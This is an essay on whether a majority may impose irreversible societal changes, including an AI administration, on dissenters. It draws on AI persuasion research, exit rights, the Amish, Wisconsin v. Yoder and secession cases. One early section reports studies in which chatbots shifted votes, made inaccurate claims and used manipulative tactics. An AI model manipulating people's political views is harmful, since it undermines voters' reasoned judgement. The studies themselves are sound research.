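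*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes the other experiments, which Lin and colleagues published in Nature. In one, more than 2,300 Americans chatted with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The chats moved support toward the AI's candidate by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of that shift remained a month later. On a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect was more than 10 points. People may have had weaker opinions about psychedelics than about Trump, and they might also have weaker opinions about an AI administration that nobody had yet seen. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, as in the United States, AIs supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones.

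Newer experiments show effects on behaviour too. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports on studies that asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The conversations increased signing mostly among people who already supported the cause, but changed opinions mostly among those who didn't. In a referendum, AI could therefore change the result by getting supporters to vote, even if opinion polls barely moved.

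A single conversation often has only a brief effect. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats talked for five minutes with a chatbot about how Republicans think about environmental policy. Most of the resulting warmth toward Republicans had faded a week later.

### From a conversation to an 80% majority

None of this shows that AI has created a majority in a real referendum. The researchers paid people to take part, and outside a survey most people may not want to spend nine minutes discussing policy with a machine. Real voters also hear from the other side. A shift in agreement doesn't always change a vote, because someone who moves from 60 to 70 on the scale would probably have voted yes anyway.

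In the 2026 contest between AI and expert debaters, 48% of initial opponents supported the position after talking to an AI. Suppose 62% of the country supported version C and every opponent had one such conversation just before the vote. If the effect carried over, support would rise to roughly 80%. This is an extreme case, with no AI on the other side, and some of the opponents in the contest might have changed their answers anyway. In this case, AI would have lifted an existing majority over a two-thirds threshold that the proposal would otherwise have missed.

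If the added support then faded as quickly as opinions did in that study, about 65% would still favour the change ten months later. Such a temporary rise might not matter much for an ordinary law, but a permanent change would remain in force after the persuasion had worn off.

The experiments provide less evidence about version B, because none of them followed people who had talked to a persuasive adviser every day for years. The effects might accumulate, or people might tire of the advice and ignore it.

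### Persuasion and manipulation

AI persuasion alone doesn't make a majority suspect. If an AI gives a voter accurate evidence that the old courts convict innocent people, and she checks it and changes her mind, her vote is better informed than before.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion is open about its goal and succeeds only if the evidence holds up under the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting facts. The paper argues that manipulation wrongs the person even if it fails or leads to a good decision.

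Many conversations in the experiments fall somewhere between the two. Nature Asia (2025) points out that Lin and colleagues' participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. But people can't scrutinise claims that arrive faster than they can check them. In the contest with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues counted about 37 checkable claims per AI conversation. The share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought their partner had lied. A yes formed this way still counts for something, since human campaigns are often misleading too, but it is weaker evidence of a considered judgement.

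An election authority would find it hard to detect manipulation by counting suspicious tactics. Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and found that how often the model used manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict how many people changed their beliefs or behaviour. The law may not help much either, because the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. In a referendum on version C, the two sides disagree about whether the result would be harmful, since supporters think it would be a benefit.

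### What would make the vote trustworthy

One remedy is to give both sides equally capable AI advocates. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology. After reading a debate between two copies of the same AI, 57.6% chose correctly, up from 41.3%. People who questioned a single AI, which might defend either statement, didn't improve. Debate therefore seems better than a lone adviser, although 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The questions also had correct answers, which a choice between loyalty to family and concern for strangers may not have.

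Giving both sides the same model may not make them equal. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions they favour. When debaters take turns, the second also has an advantage, which simultaneous statements would remove. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the companies supplying the models could decide which positions the models will argue for. If one of those companies hoped to run version C, the dissenters would have good reason to want an advocate supplied by someone else.

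A country could also limit AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed. When the researchers did this, the AI's 4.1-point lead over specially coached debaters disappeared. The limit would help dissenters who wanted to argue their own case, but it would also slow the delivery of accurate information.

Vargiu and Nai want campaigns to disclose when voters are talking to AI, and developers to disclose what they trained it to do. Voters are entitled to know both. But disclosure probably won't reduce the AI's influence much, since labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive in earlier research.

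A cooling-off period between the campaign and the vote looks more promising, because much of the measured effect fades within months. It would work only if the persuasion stopped in the meantime, which would be hard to arrange if people still consulted the same advisers about everything else.

Requiring two yes votes a year apart would protect the country from a brief surge of support. If an unpopular proposal had a 10% chance of winning any one vote, it would have a 1% chance of winning two in a row, provided the votes were independent. The votes would be far from independent if advisers favoured the change before both. In version B, the country should hold both votes before the programme starts, because each year of advice makes a later vote less informative.

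The country could try to measure AI's influence on the vote. It might ask 2,000 randomly chosen adults to avoid AI advice throughout the campaign, then compare their votes with everyone else's. The sample would be accurate to within about two percentage points. If 78% of it voted yes, AI had probably made little difference, but if only 60% did, the overall result would be much less convincing. The comparison would probably understate AI's influence, because participants would still talk to friends who used it.

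### Dissenters whom AI persuaded

The same doubts apply to the 2 million dissenters. AI can argue against a change as well as for it, and some of them may have supported version C until a chatbot frightened them with false stories about it. If 500,000 dissenters had changed sides in this way, support without AI would have been 85%. Supporters could fairly object to a rule that checked only how people came to say yes.

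A refusal needs closer examination when it would bind other people. A patient may refuse surgery for a bad reason, or for no reason, and the surgeon still may not operate. Dissenters in version A who only want to opt out therefore don't have to show that their objections are free of AI influence. Dissenters who want to stop the change for everyone need better grounds, because a veto affects 8 million other people.

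For both patients and countries, a mistaken refusal is also usually easier to correct than a mistaken acceptance. But a refusal can be irreversible too, as the burns patient's death shows.

### Children and people not yet born

Young children and people who don't exist yet can't consent to any of these changes. Parents already make lasting choices for their children, such as a first language or a religion. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a right to an open future, so adults should keep some choices open until the child is old enough to make them. In version A, this supports a minimum age for the procedure, as long as the procedure works about as well at 18 as at 8. If it works only in a young brain, parents who wait or refuse would be making a permanent choice for their child, just as parents who accept would.

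Brennan's gradual path makes the problem worse. To prevent any adult from experiencing a radical change, it requires some enhancements before birth or in early childhood, with later changes measured from a baseline taken at age two or older. The children would probably feel no break with an earlier self, and might be content. But the procedure would again have helped to produce the approval.

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that if moral enhancement became safe, there would be strong reasons to make it compulsory, as education is, because the people who most needed it would be the least likely to volunteer. Such enhancement might strengthen altruism or the sense of justice by biological means. They called for research into it because they thought advances in science and cognitive enhancement would make it easier for a few people to kill millions.

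In 2019, Parker Crutchfield argued that if moral enhancement should be compulsory, it should also be covert. He treated moral enhancement as a public health matter and claimed that a secret programme would protect liberty and autonomy better than an open one. Any compulsory programme violates the condition that consent be voluntary, and a secret one would also deprive people of information and of any chance to object or withdraw. Crutchfield's argument is conditional, so a reader could equally take it as a reason to reject compulsion. According to Brennan, Crutchfield had concluded a year earlier that moral enhancement could in effect kill a person's past self, much as Agar fears.

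John Harris objects that moral enhancement could take away people's freedom to do wrong, and that doing right has less value without that freedom. Persson and Savulescu reply that enhanced people would be as free as those who are already kind and fair. Vojin Rakić accepts moral enhancement but thinks it should be voluntary, perhaps with incentives.

Persson and Savulescu's argument also allows hardly anyone to opt out. If the danger is that a single person could kill millions, enhancing 99% of the 10 million adults would still leave 100,000 who might do it, as well as everyone abroad. Controlling access to the weapons might achieve more without altering anyone's mind. People also disagree about which values count as moral. Many dissenters in version B think a person who puts strangers before family has become worse, and a compulsory programme would settle that dispute by altering the dissenters'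 values.

People not yet born don't consent to the present courts either, so their lack of consent matters less than whether they can change what they inherit. If people live for about 60 years after turning 18, roughly 170,000 people join the 10 million adults each year. Twenty years after a permanent vote for version C, a third of all adults would never have had a chance to accept or reject their government. A binding vote every ten years would give each new adult that chance by the age of 28.

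## The right to leave and what makes it real

A dissenter who loses the vote may still be able to leave, and many liberal philosophers think this affects what a group may do to its members. Hardly anyone objects when a monastery requires silence and obedience, because a monk can walk out. Green (1998), in *Rights of Exit*, observes that churches, universities and families all impose restrictions on their members that would be obviously unjust if a state imposed them on its citizens. People who complain may be told to "love it or leave it". If that answer is good enough for a whole country, the 8 million supporters could give it to the 2 million dissenters.

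### Exit, voice and the archipelago

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people can respond to a failing firm, organisation or state. They can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). A believable threat to leave makes complaints harder to ignore. But if leaving is easy, the people who care most may go first, and those who remain lose their best critics.

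In the example, a majority for repeal would need just over 3 million supporters to change their minds if the 2 million critics stayed, and just over 4 million if all the critics emigrated. Exit would protect the people who left, but it would make the change harder to reverse for anyone who came to regret it.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick proposes a political ideal in which people may found communities, set the rules and leave whenever they like. A community could ban private property or alcohol, which Nozick thinks no state may do, but it could not force its way of life on the others. Under this framework, supporters of version C could put themselves, but not the dissenters, under an AI administration. Nozick admits that real communities affect their neighbours, that moving is costly and that some communities keep their members ignorant. He also thinks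 that children must somehow learn what other ways of life exist.

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas goes further in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He pictures society as a group of islands, each governing itself by its own beliefs, with no higher authority to correct them. Baccarini and Perhat (2021), in *Living According to Conscience*, explain that he wants to protect conscience, which he considers the most important human motive. The islands must tolerate one another, may not practise slavery or physical coercion, and must let their members leave. Within those limits, they may treat members as unequally as their traditions require.

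Under Kukathas's theory, the 8 million would be one community among several, with no authority over those that rejected the transformation. This protects the 2 million well as a group, but it gives much less protection to an unhappy person inside one of their communities.

### Fatima and Meliha

Kukathas gives the example of Fatima, a wife and mother who has no wish to leave her village, though nobody would stop her if she tried. In his view she is free, even if she does not know that she could leave. His right of exit is therefore formal. It forbids others from holding her back but does not require anyone to help her leave.

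Baccarini and Perhat reply that Fatima is an easy case because she is content. They imagine Meliha, who lives in a closed community where her husband makes every important decision. She thinks this is unjust, but she believes that women live like this everywhere, so her right to leave is useless to her. Even if she learned about other communities, she might not survive the journey to one, and if she did, she would arrive without the skills to live decently.

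Kukathas answers that every choice has drawbacks. An employer who raises a worker's wage makes it more expensive for her to quit, and nobody thinks the employer has wronged her. But unlike the employer, who makes staying better, Meliha's community makes leaving worse. Baccarini and Perhat object that all Meliha's prospects outside the community are miserable because of the community's own practices.

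The philosopher Susan Moller Okin called for a realistic right of exit in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002). In many traditional groups, girls get less schooling than boys, marry earlier and learn to defer to others. The people with most reason to leave may therefore be the least able to do so. Okin also thought many of them would much rather have fair treatment within their group than a chance to give up their families and culture.

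Even a realistic right of exit may not justify everything that happens to people who stay. Green asks whether leaving a social group is so much less risky than leaving a state that the group's members need no other rights. Few people would excuse a government for jailing its critics on the grounds that its border was open. The view that exit is enough rests on an inference that Weinstock (2005) describes in *Beyond exit rights*: a member who is free to leave but stays must value membership more than an end to the harsh treatment. That may be true, but it doesn't make the treatment acceptable. A woman can stay with a husband who hits her for her children's sake and still have a valid complaint against him.

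### What a person needs in order to leave

To be able to leave, a member needs somewhere to go and skills that are useful outside the group, as well as knowledge and money. The group must also leave her family alone after she has gone. A group can undermine any of these conditions without physically stopping anyone from leaving. For example, Hutterites, a Christian group related to the Amish, own nearly everything in common. Green mentions two Hutterites who sued for a share of the assets after their colony expelled them. Canada's Supreme Court rejected their claim in 1970, out of respect for the group's religious autonomy. States have also used money to discourage people from leaving. In 1972 the Soviet Union began charging emigrants for their university education, and the fee could equal several years' pay.

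Nearly all of this literature concerns one person leaving a small, strict group for a liberal society. A dissenter who leaves a transformed country faces a different problem.

| What exit requires | Leaving a strict community | Leaving a transformed country |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Learning that people live differently outside | Easy for the first generation, harder for grandchildren who never saw the old way of life |
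| Money | Enough to live on until the first wages | Selling a home, perhaps while many other dissenters are selling theirs |
| Skills | Schooling that outside employers accept | Another language, and a trade that people elsewhere still practise |
| A destination | The surrounding society, where the person is already a citizen | A foreign state that is willing to admit her and has not made the same change |
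| Safety for family | Relatives may still see her | Relatives who stay keep their jobs, pensions and contact with her |

The biggest difference is where people can go. Someone who leaves a strict community in Ohio is already an American citizen and can look for work the same day. The 2 million would need another government's permission to enter, and they might not qualify as refugees, since losing a vote isn't persecution.

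Sharp's *The Right to Emigrate* (2023) defends a right to leave one's state even when life there is good. Norway protects its citizens' basic rights, but it would still wrong them by forbidding them to emigrate. The wrong is more than a loss of places to live. If Canada justly annexed the United States and then banned emigration, Canadians could move around a far larger territory than before, but Sharp thinks the ban would be in one respect as bad as if Canada had kept its old borders. He argues that people have a claim not to be anyone's social inferiors, that political rule is often unequal, and that being able to leave makes the inequality easier to escape. He concludes that people also need a corresponding right to enter other states, since a right to leave is of little use if no other state will let them in.

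### If every country has changed

Some arguments for exit fail when no unchanged place is left. One is that people who stay have consented. Sharp rejects this even for today's states, because few people know that living somewhere is supposed to count as consent, and the costs of emigrating are often very high. Green notes that the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke thought people who left could found a new commonwealth "in vacuis locis", in empty places. Many of the places that Europeans called empty were inhabited, and hardly any empty places remain. If every country had adopted version C, a dissenter's staying would show only that she had no alternative.

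Hirschman's argument about pressure also weakens. A state that fears losing its doctors and taxpayers has a reason to treat them well, but one in which AI does most of the work and produces most of the revenue would lose much less if 2 million people left, and might even want them to leave.

Sharp's argument holds as long as dissenters still have somewhere to go, so countries have a reason not to all make the same irreversible change at once. Dissenters might also try to create such a place by seceding with part of the territory or settling a world set aside for people who want to live without AI.

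The argument from conscience holds even when dissenters have nowhere else to go. If nobody should have to live in a way that she can't in good conscience accept, the majority has a stronger reason to let a dissenter live differently where she is when she can't leave. In practice, that means a separate community inside the transformed country.

### How the Amish decide what to adopt

The best-known communities of this kind are the Amish, Christians whose tradition goes back to sixteenth-century Swiss Anabaptists and who still travel by horse and buggy. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* estimates that 421,200 of them lived in the United States and Canada in June 2026, and that their number doubles about every twenty years. People often mention them in discussions of AI. Harding's *Bill Gates Says Some Will Live ‘Like The Amish’* reports Gates's prediction that much of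 humanity may choose not to live at the technological frontier.

The Amish accept some technology. Nolt, in *You hold the whole world in your hand*, explains that each church district, a congregation of a few dozen households at most, reviews its rules twice a year before communion. Baptised men and women have equal votes, and anyone who wants a change has to make the case for it. Members care more about how a device will affect family and church than about whether it is efficient. Many districts therefore let people use things they are not allowed to own. For instance, a man may hire a driver but not buy a car, because owning one would make him more independent of other people.

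Amish churches have also changed their minds. In the early 1900s, households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed telephones. Gossip over the lines led to a series of conflicts, and in 1910 the households jointly disconnected their phones. Families later shared telephone booths at the ends of their lanes. A century afterwards, Nolt found districts in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania where members had replaced their mobile phones with bulky wireless sets that could make calls but not reach the internet. In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, Ems describes a similar "black-box phone", which building crews share and plug into a vehicle's cigarette lighter. The phone is deliberately awkward to carry, and everyone nearby can hear the conversation.

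Members who dislike their district's decisions can often move to another district and remain Amish. North America has 3,285 districts, and according to Elizabethtown College, the Amish sometimes start new settlements to resolve conflicts within a church. Amish America's *The Amish Now Live In Mexico* (2026) counts 728 settlements and notes that several new factions have recently formed in Lancaster County. This arrangement is close to Kukathas's archipelago, except that the communities are all subject to American law.

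One weakness of the method as a model for the 2 million is that it relies on the majority. Amish people hire drivers who own cars, sell furniture to customers who order online, and can watch what a technology does to their neighbours before deciding about it. Members of the strictest group in upstate New York ask non-Amish neighbours to make telephone calls for them. If the majority stopped building roads that a horse can use, or stopped buying handmade furniture, the Amish would find it much harder to live apart.

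The other weakness is that reviewing a technology after people have tried it works only if they can still judge it fairly. A telephone can spread gossip, but it can't argue that people should keep it. Some Amish people now use AI, and *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026) describes an Ohio man whose wife caught him using a chatbot to write her Valentine. Dupré's *Amish Romance* quotes the same man, a minister and business owner, as saying his people are "not just opening the door to anything". But if a district used version B's advisers for six months and then voted on whether to keep them, the advisers might already have changed the values people were voting with.

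### What American law lets the Amish refuse

In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for three Amish fathers who had kept their children, aged 14 and 15, out of high school. State law required attendance until 16, and a lower court had fined each father five dollars. The Amish accepted eight years of school but thought high school would teach competition and worldly success at the age when children should be learning farm work and preparing for baptism.

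Wisconsin's compulsory schooling law left the Amish to either give up their beliefs or move somewhere more tolerant. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, the Supreme Court refused to treat moving as a solution. It called the forced migration of religious minorities an evil that the Constitution's religion clauses were meant to prevent.

Most of the 2 million would get little help from *Yoder*, however. The Court said that the Amish would have lost if they had merely rejected modern values, as the writer Henry David Thoreau did at Walden Pond. Someone who refuses version C because she wants to be able to vote her rulers out has a political objection, so she is in Thoreau's position. The Amish could also point to three centuries of history and a record of supporting themselves, and the Court doubted that many other groups could do the same. A community that forms in response to a new technology can't have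 a long history of living without it.

The exemption from Social Security, the American public pension system, has similar limits. Congress wrote it in 1965 with the Amish in mind. It covers members of any religious sect that has existed continuously since the end of 1950, objects to such benefits and provides for its own dependants. Members must give up the benefits as well as the taxes, so nobody else pays for their old age.

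In *United States v. Lee* (1982), the Supreme Court refused to extend this exemption. Edwin Lee, an Amish farmer and carpenter, would not pay Social Security taxes for the Amish men he employed. The justices accepted that paying would violate his faith. But they thought the tax system couldn't work if each religious group could choose what to pay, and that exempting an employer would impose his religion on his workers. In 1988, Congress exempted Amish employers whose workers belong to the same kind of sect.

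The two cases suggest that courts will exempt dissenters more readily when the refusal barely burdens outsiders. A dissenter in version A who declines the enhancement resembles the fathers in *Yoder*. A dissenter in version C who rejects the administration's courts resembles Lee once she has a dispute with someone who accepts them.

### Rumspringa as a test of exit

Amish people join the church as adults. From about 16 until they decide whether to be baptised, they go through rumspringa, when they have less parental supervision and some try cars, alcohol or smartphones. Anyone who leaves before baptism has broken no promise. Elizabethtown College explains that those who are baptised promise to obey the church's rules, knowing that they may be excommunicated if they don't. In many communities, members then shun the person, which Ems says can be devastating.

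In *Consenting Adults?* (2005), the political scientist Steven Mazie used the Amish practice of rumspringa to show how hard it is to specify a sufficient right of exit. In some ways rumspringa is better than what most religions offer, since young people get a trial period and then decide as adults. But weekends with friends teach a teenager very little about life as a nurse or an engineer. Someone with eight years of schooling would need several more to become either, and she would disappoint the people she knew by starting.

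Retention rates don't show whether the choice to join is free. Elizabethtown College reports that at least 85% of Amish children join the church, so up to 15% do not, and leaving is clearly possible. Justice William Douglas, who dissented in part in *Yoder*, cited a loss of 30% in one Pennsylvania church and reports of up to 50% elsewhere. The American Spectator's *Amish Population Surpasses 400,000* notes, citing Nolt, that retention has risen over the past hundred years. Amish life may have become more attractive as businesses replaced scarce farmland, or leaving may have become harder because employers now ask for diplomas that few of them wanted in 1920.

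The second explanation matters more for the 2 million. Until 1933, eight years of school satisfied Wisconsin law. The Amish kept doing what they had always done while everyone else changed. In version A, the children of dissenters could likewise fall further behind each decade, even though their parents had changed nothing.

### What dissenters owe their children

Some children of dissenters will want the transformation. Kukathas concedes that his theory leaves children at the mercy of their groups, and that practices as harmful as female genital mutilation could continue. He accepts this because he distrusts states that decide what is morally right for everyone. Hardly any defender of the 2 million dissenters needs to accept such harms. The dissenters' case is that nobody should make a permanent choice for them, and it would be odd if they could make one for their children.

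The justices in *Yoder* disagreed about how much to ask of parents. The majority feared that if a state could "save" children by requiring two more years of school, it would largely decide their religious future. Justice Byron White joined the majority but found the question close. He wrote that some Amish children might want to become physicists or ballet dancers, and that the case would have been very different if the parents had refused all schooling. Justice Douglas thought the courts should ask the children. Only one of the three children, Frieda Yoder, had testified, and she agreed with her parents. He would therefore have ruled for her father alone and sent the other two cases back.

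White's reasoning could endanger dissenters as the gap widens. Baccarini and Perhat hold that a free society must give people the capabilities they need to leave their communities. If almost every job outside required an enhanced brain, supporters of enhancement could argue that dissenters' children need it to be free to leave. If they prevailed, a rule meant to protect minorities within the minority would end the whole community within a generation.

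This doesn't follow if the procedure works at 18. Parents would then owe their children an honest account of life outside, enough education to manage there, some contact with enhanced people, and a promise not to cut them off if they chose the procedure. The state could reasonably check the schooling and pay for the operation.

Baccarini and Perhat ask only that people have decent prospects when they leave, not the best ones. By that standard, parents could refuse even a procedure that worked only in childhood, as long as unenhanced adults could still find work, friends and medical care in the wider society. Those prospects would depend mostly on the 8 million, and if the 8 million let them disappear, they would be in a weak position to blame the parents.

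Version B needs a different kind of rumspringa. A teenager can drive a car for a year and still decide freely to give it up, but a year with a persuasive AI adviser might leave her unable to choose freely. She could instead spend time with families who use the advisers, or use one for a few weeks and then wait some months before choosing, since the measured effects of AI persuasion mostly fade.

### Leaving with a right to return

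The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right to leave any country and to return to their own. It includes no general right to enter another country, only a right to seek asylum from persecution.

A right to return makes leaving less risky. Suppose a dissenter thinks that life abroad is equally likely to be 10 units better or 10 units worse than staying. Her expected gain from leaving for good is zero. If she can return early when life abroad turns out worse, losing only 2 units in total, her expected gain from leaving is 4. The right also helps people who never return, because some of them wouldn't have dared to leave without it.

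A right to return would have to let emigrants come back without the enhancement. A country that readmitted only those who had it would be offering them the transformation again, with their old homes as the inducement. Even without that condition, emigrants would return to a changed place. In version C, they could rejoin their families and live in their old neighborhoods, but they could not vote the government out.

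Emigrants might also want to keep their votes, as many countries allow. If the 2 million could vote from abroad, repeal would again need only 3 million supporters to change their minds. Supporters would object that people who had escaped the administration were deciding whether others could keep it. One compromise is to let emigrants vote for a fixed period, say ten years, while they are still likely to return.

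The children of dissenters who leave have a separate claim. A girl born abroad may never have seen the transformed country and may want to live there at 18. If the country grants citizenship only to people born there, her parents' departure has taken that option from her. A right of entry for emigrants' children would place little burden on the majority and would weaken the complaint that dissenters choose for their descendants.

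People who leave a dissenting community may later want to return. The Amish generally readmit an excommunicated member who confesses and accepts the rules again. A community that had fled version B's advisers would have reason to be more careful, because people returning from years of advice could vote to bring the advisers in. It could let them move back at once but make them wait a few years before voting. In version A, the operation can't be undone, so an 18-year-old who chose it could never return if the community refused to live with enhanced people.

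## Secession as a way for a dissenting group to leave with its territory

An emigrant needs another state to let her in. A group that secedes avoids this problem by turning the land it already lives on into a new state. The 2 million dissenters could then keep their homes, courts and elections. But the country's other 8 million people may not want to give up that land.

Sometimes both sides agree to a secession. In August 1905, 368,208 Norwegians voted to end their union with Sweden and 184 voted to keep it, and the two governments then negotiated the terms. Philosophers argue mostly about unilateral secession, in which a group leaves without the consent of the rest of the country.

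### Leaving by choice and leaving as a remedy

Under choice theories, a group that wants to secede doesn't need a grievance. Webb (2006), in *Is There a Liberal Right to Secede from a Liberal State?*, describes the philosopher Harry Beran's version, which is based on consent. Beran holds that a state has no enforceable claims on people beyond those they have freely accepted, so if most members of a group want to leave, the rest of the country should normally let them. He makes an exception for a group that means to oppress or exploit a smaller group that can't itself secede.

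The philosopher Christopher Heath Wellman thinks an unlimited right to choose one's political partners would lead to anarchy, because a state could not keep the peace if any person could withdraw and leave a gap in its territory. In *A Theory of Secession* (2005), he therefore limits the right to groups that win a majority vote in their territory, are able and willing to govern themselves well, and would leave behind a country that can still function. He compares this to no-fault divorce, in which neither spouse has to prove mistreatment. He does not favor secession, but thinks people can have a right to separate even when separating is a mistake.

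Allen Buchanan, the best-known defender of the remedial theory, compares secession to revolution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession* lists three injustices that can justify it on his account: large-scale violations of basic human rights, unjust annexation, and a state's persistent violation of an agreement to let a group govern itself. Even then, secession is a last resort. The theory has the advantage of giving states a reason to behave well, since under it a reasonably just state can't lose territory without its consent.

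The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that each theory fits some circumstances and not others. Croatia's departure from Yugoslavia set off a war. Where war is likely, it makes sense to demand proof of grave injustice first, but it would have been unreasonable for Sweden to demand such proof from the Norwegians. The strength of the 2 million's claim would therefore depend partly on how dangerous the break was likely to be. Awkwardly, the 8 million could then weaken the claim by threatening to fight.

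### Whether the transformation gives dissenters a claim

On Wellman's theory, the 2 million have a right to secede if they are a majority in some territory and both the new state and the remaining one could function. They would have had this right even before anyone proposed the transformation. They are numerous enough to run a state, since Slovenia has fewer than 2 million adults.

Webb asks what liberal reason a group could have for leaving a state that already protects its members' freedom. Dissenters in version A, the voluntary brain enhancement, would find this hard to answer, because they would keep all their rights if they stayed and a new state would mainly give them a different job market. In version C, the AI administration, dissenters could easily answer that a new state would have elections and the old one would not.

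Under the remedial theory, the case for secession differs across the three versions. In version A, nobody has to have the operation, so there is no injustice to remedy, though compulsory surgery would clearly be one. In version B, people can ignore the AI advisers, so a claim would probably have to rest on manipulation. Version C offers the strongest case for secession. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to periodic and genuine elections, and the administration would take that right from 10 million people at once. Someone who recognizes fewer basic rights could still reply that an administration that protects everyone's life, property and religion is not committing the kind of abuse that justifies secession under the theory.

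*Secession as a Remedial Right* (Seymour 2007) also describes the theory as requiring that the state has already caused the group important harms. The day after the vote on version C, the dissenters would not meet this requirement, because they would have suffered nothing beyond losing a referendum. By the time they do meet it, there may be no parliament to negotiate with and no court to hear their case.

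Secession can be treated as self-defence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does for high-risk cases, where a group may leave to avoid gross violations of its basic rights. Someone defending herself doesn't have to wait until she is hit, so a group could leave before its rights are violated if the threat is definite enough. A law that abolishes elections on a fixed date would be definite enough, but an opinion poll showing 80% support for such a law would not.

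Claims about future injustice are easy to abuse, however. Seven American slave states seceded between December 1860 and February 1861, before Abraham Lincoln took office, because they feared what his government would do to slavery. The threat has to be to something the group is entitled to keep, which includes the 2 million's right to remove their rulers but not a right to own people.

Dissenters could also prepare a claim in advance by getting the country to promise their region self-government before it adopts version C. If the administration later broke that promise, they would have a grievance already on Buchanan's list. Slobodan Milošević's destruction of Kosovo's autonomy in 1989 is a standard example. The broken promise would give the dissenters a right to leave but no means of enforcing it.

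A less developed view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, bases the case for secession on the alienation of permanent political minorities, whose basic values the state's institutions will never reflect. This describes the 2 million in version C well. But the philosopher Anna Stilz thinks that alienation usually justifies more self-government within the state, and that a group can justify breaking up the state only if there is also an injustice.

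### Quebec and the duty to negotiate

On 30 October 1995, Quebecers voted on whether their province should become sovereign after offering Canada a new economic and political partnership. The No side won by 50.6% to 49.4%, a margin of 54,288 votes, on a turnout of 93.5%. The reference to a partnership left doubt about what a Yes vote would mean, and the Quebec and federal governments had not agreed on how large a majority would be enough.

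The federal government then asked the Supreme Court of Canada whether Quebec could leave on its own. In 1998 the Court answered that neither Canadian nor international law gave Quebec that right. But it held that a clear majority for secession on a clear question would oblige Quebec and the rest of Canada to negotiate in good faith, and that neither could dictate the terms. The Court left politicians to decide what counted as a clear majority and a clear question.

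Parliament responded in 2000 with the Clarity Act, which has the House of Commons decide before a referendum whether the question is clear, and afterwards whether the majority is clear, considering its size and the turnout. The act sets no percentage for a clear majority. It rules out questions that obscure the issue with other possibilities, such as a partnership. Any departure also needs a constitutional amendment after talks on assets, debts, borders and minority rights. Quebec's legislature passed its own law the same year, under which half the valid votes plus one is enough. The two governments therefore still disagree about whether a bare majority is enough, the point that mattered most in 1995.

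A duty to negotiate would suit the 2 million. It gives them more than a request the majority can refuse, and gives the majority some protection against a sudden departure. But it only works if both parties can make a deal and keep it. In version C, the talks would therefore have to finish before the AI administration replaced the parliament conducting them.

The Court's remarks on international law would help the dissenters less. It said a people might have a right to secede if a state denied a definable group meaningful access to government, but it didn't decide the point. Version C denies everybody that access, so the administration could reply that it had not singled the dissenters out.

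Some people would go beyond a duty to negotiate and put a right to secede in the constitution. Sunstein has argued against this because a minority could threaten to leave whenever it lost a vote, which would amount to a veto. Buchanan replies that a constitution can make leaving slow and difficult enough to discourage bluffing. Ethiopia's constitution requires a two-thirds vote in the region's legislature and then a referendum, which the federal government must hold within three years. Wellman accepts that the threat of secession would change politics, but thinks the change might be an improvement. In the example, 8 million people who wanted to keep a valuable region might agree to make the AI administration reversible.

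### Montenegro's extra five points

The 2003 charter of Montenegro's union with Serbia allowed either member to hold a referendum on leaving after three years. Montenegro's government and opposition could not agree on the rules, so the European Union proposed that independence should require 55% of valid votes and a turnout of at least half. Both sides accepted the proposal.

On 21 May 2006, Montenegrins voted for independence by 230,661 to 185,002, on a turnout of more than 86%. The 55.5% share in favour exceeded the 55% threshold by about 2,000 votes. Montenegro declared independence on 3 June, Serbia recognised it within two weeks, and Montenegro joined the United Nations by the end of the month.

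The charter, the agreed 55% threshold and Serbia's willingness to accept the result probably all helped to keep the separation peaceful. But the threshold could have prolonged the dispute if 54% had voted to leave. Several northern municipalities voted to stay with Serbia but had to leave with everyone else.

### Jura and the minorities that new borders create

Switzerland tried to avoid that last problem by letting smaller and smaller areas vote. In 1815, the Congress of Vienna gave a French-speaking region, the Jura, to the mostly German-speaking canton of Bern. The north of the region was largely Catholic and the south, like Bern, largely Protestant. After decades of conflict, Bern's voters agreed in 1970 to a sequence of referendums. The whole region would vote first on forming a new canton. Districts that disagreed with the result could then hold their own vote, and so could individual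 communes along the resulting border.

On 23 June 1974, the seven districts voted by 36,802 to 34,057 for a new canton. Three northern districts voted yes and the other four voted no. The results show how many voters each possible border would have left on the side they didn't want.

| Border | Yes voters left in Bern | No voters taken into the new canton | Total on the wrong side |
|---|---|---|---|
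| No new canton | 36,802 | 0 | 36,802 |
| All seven districts leave | 0 | 34,057 | 34,057 |
| Only the three northern districts leave | 12,556 | 8,572 | 21,128 |

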